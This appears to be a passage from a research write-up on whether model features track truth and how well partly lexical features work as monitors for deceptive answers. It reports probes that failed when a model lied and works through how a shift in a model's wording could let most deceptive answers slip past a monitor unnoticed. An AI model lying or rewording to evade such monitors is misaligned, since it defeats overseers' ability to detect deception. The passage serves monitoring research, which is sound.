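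A feature can't track facts that the model doesn't know, so experimenters should first find out which questions the model can answer under a neutral prompt. On these questions, truth coincides with what the model treats as true. The two differ on questions that the model confidently gets wrong, and a feature that follows the model's mistakes there is better described as tracking what the model treats as true.

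### Lexical features as monitors

A feature that fails some of these tests may still be useful for monitoring, which requires only that it fire more often on the outputs of interest. A detector for "myth" can find passages about misconceptions, and if it is labeled accurately, users will know what it misses. The spectrum study suggests that general truth directions may be good enough for monitoring but not for steering, though it does not make this argument for lexical features.

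A feature's correlation with truth can fail in the situations a monitor is meant to catch. Jayabahu's probes worked perfectly on ally trials but ranked the truth backwards when the model lied. Fitting a better probe required labelled examples of deception, which may not be available for a model that has not yet been caught lying.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, and a partly lexical feature fires on 60 of them and on 297 of the honest ones. A monitor using this feature flags 357 answers, about one in six of which is deceptive. If the model's wording changes so that the feature fires on only 5 of the deceptive answers but the same number of honest ones, the monitor still flags 302. Someone watching only the number of flags might not notice that the monitor now misses 95 of the 100 deceptive answers, up from 40.

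Such features are therefore reasonable for choosing which texts people read, as long as people also read a random sample of the rest. If a feature only detects certain words, an ordinary text search is more reliable and takes less compute. A partly lexical feature is worth using only if it finds cases that the search misses, and its failure to activate should never count as evidence that an answer is honest.
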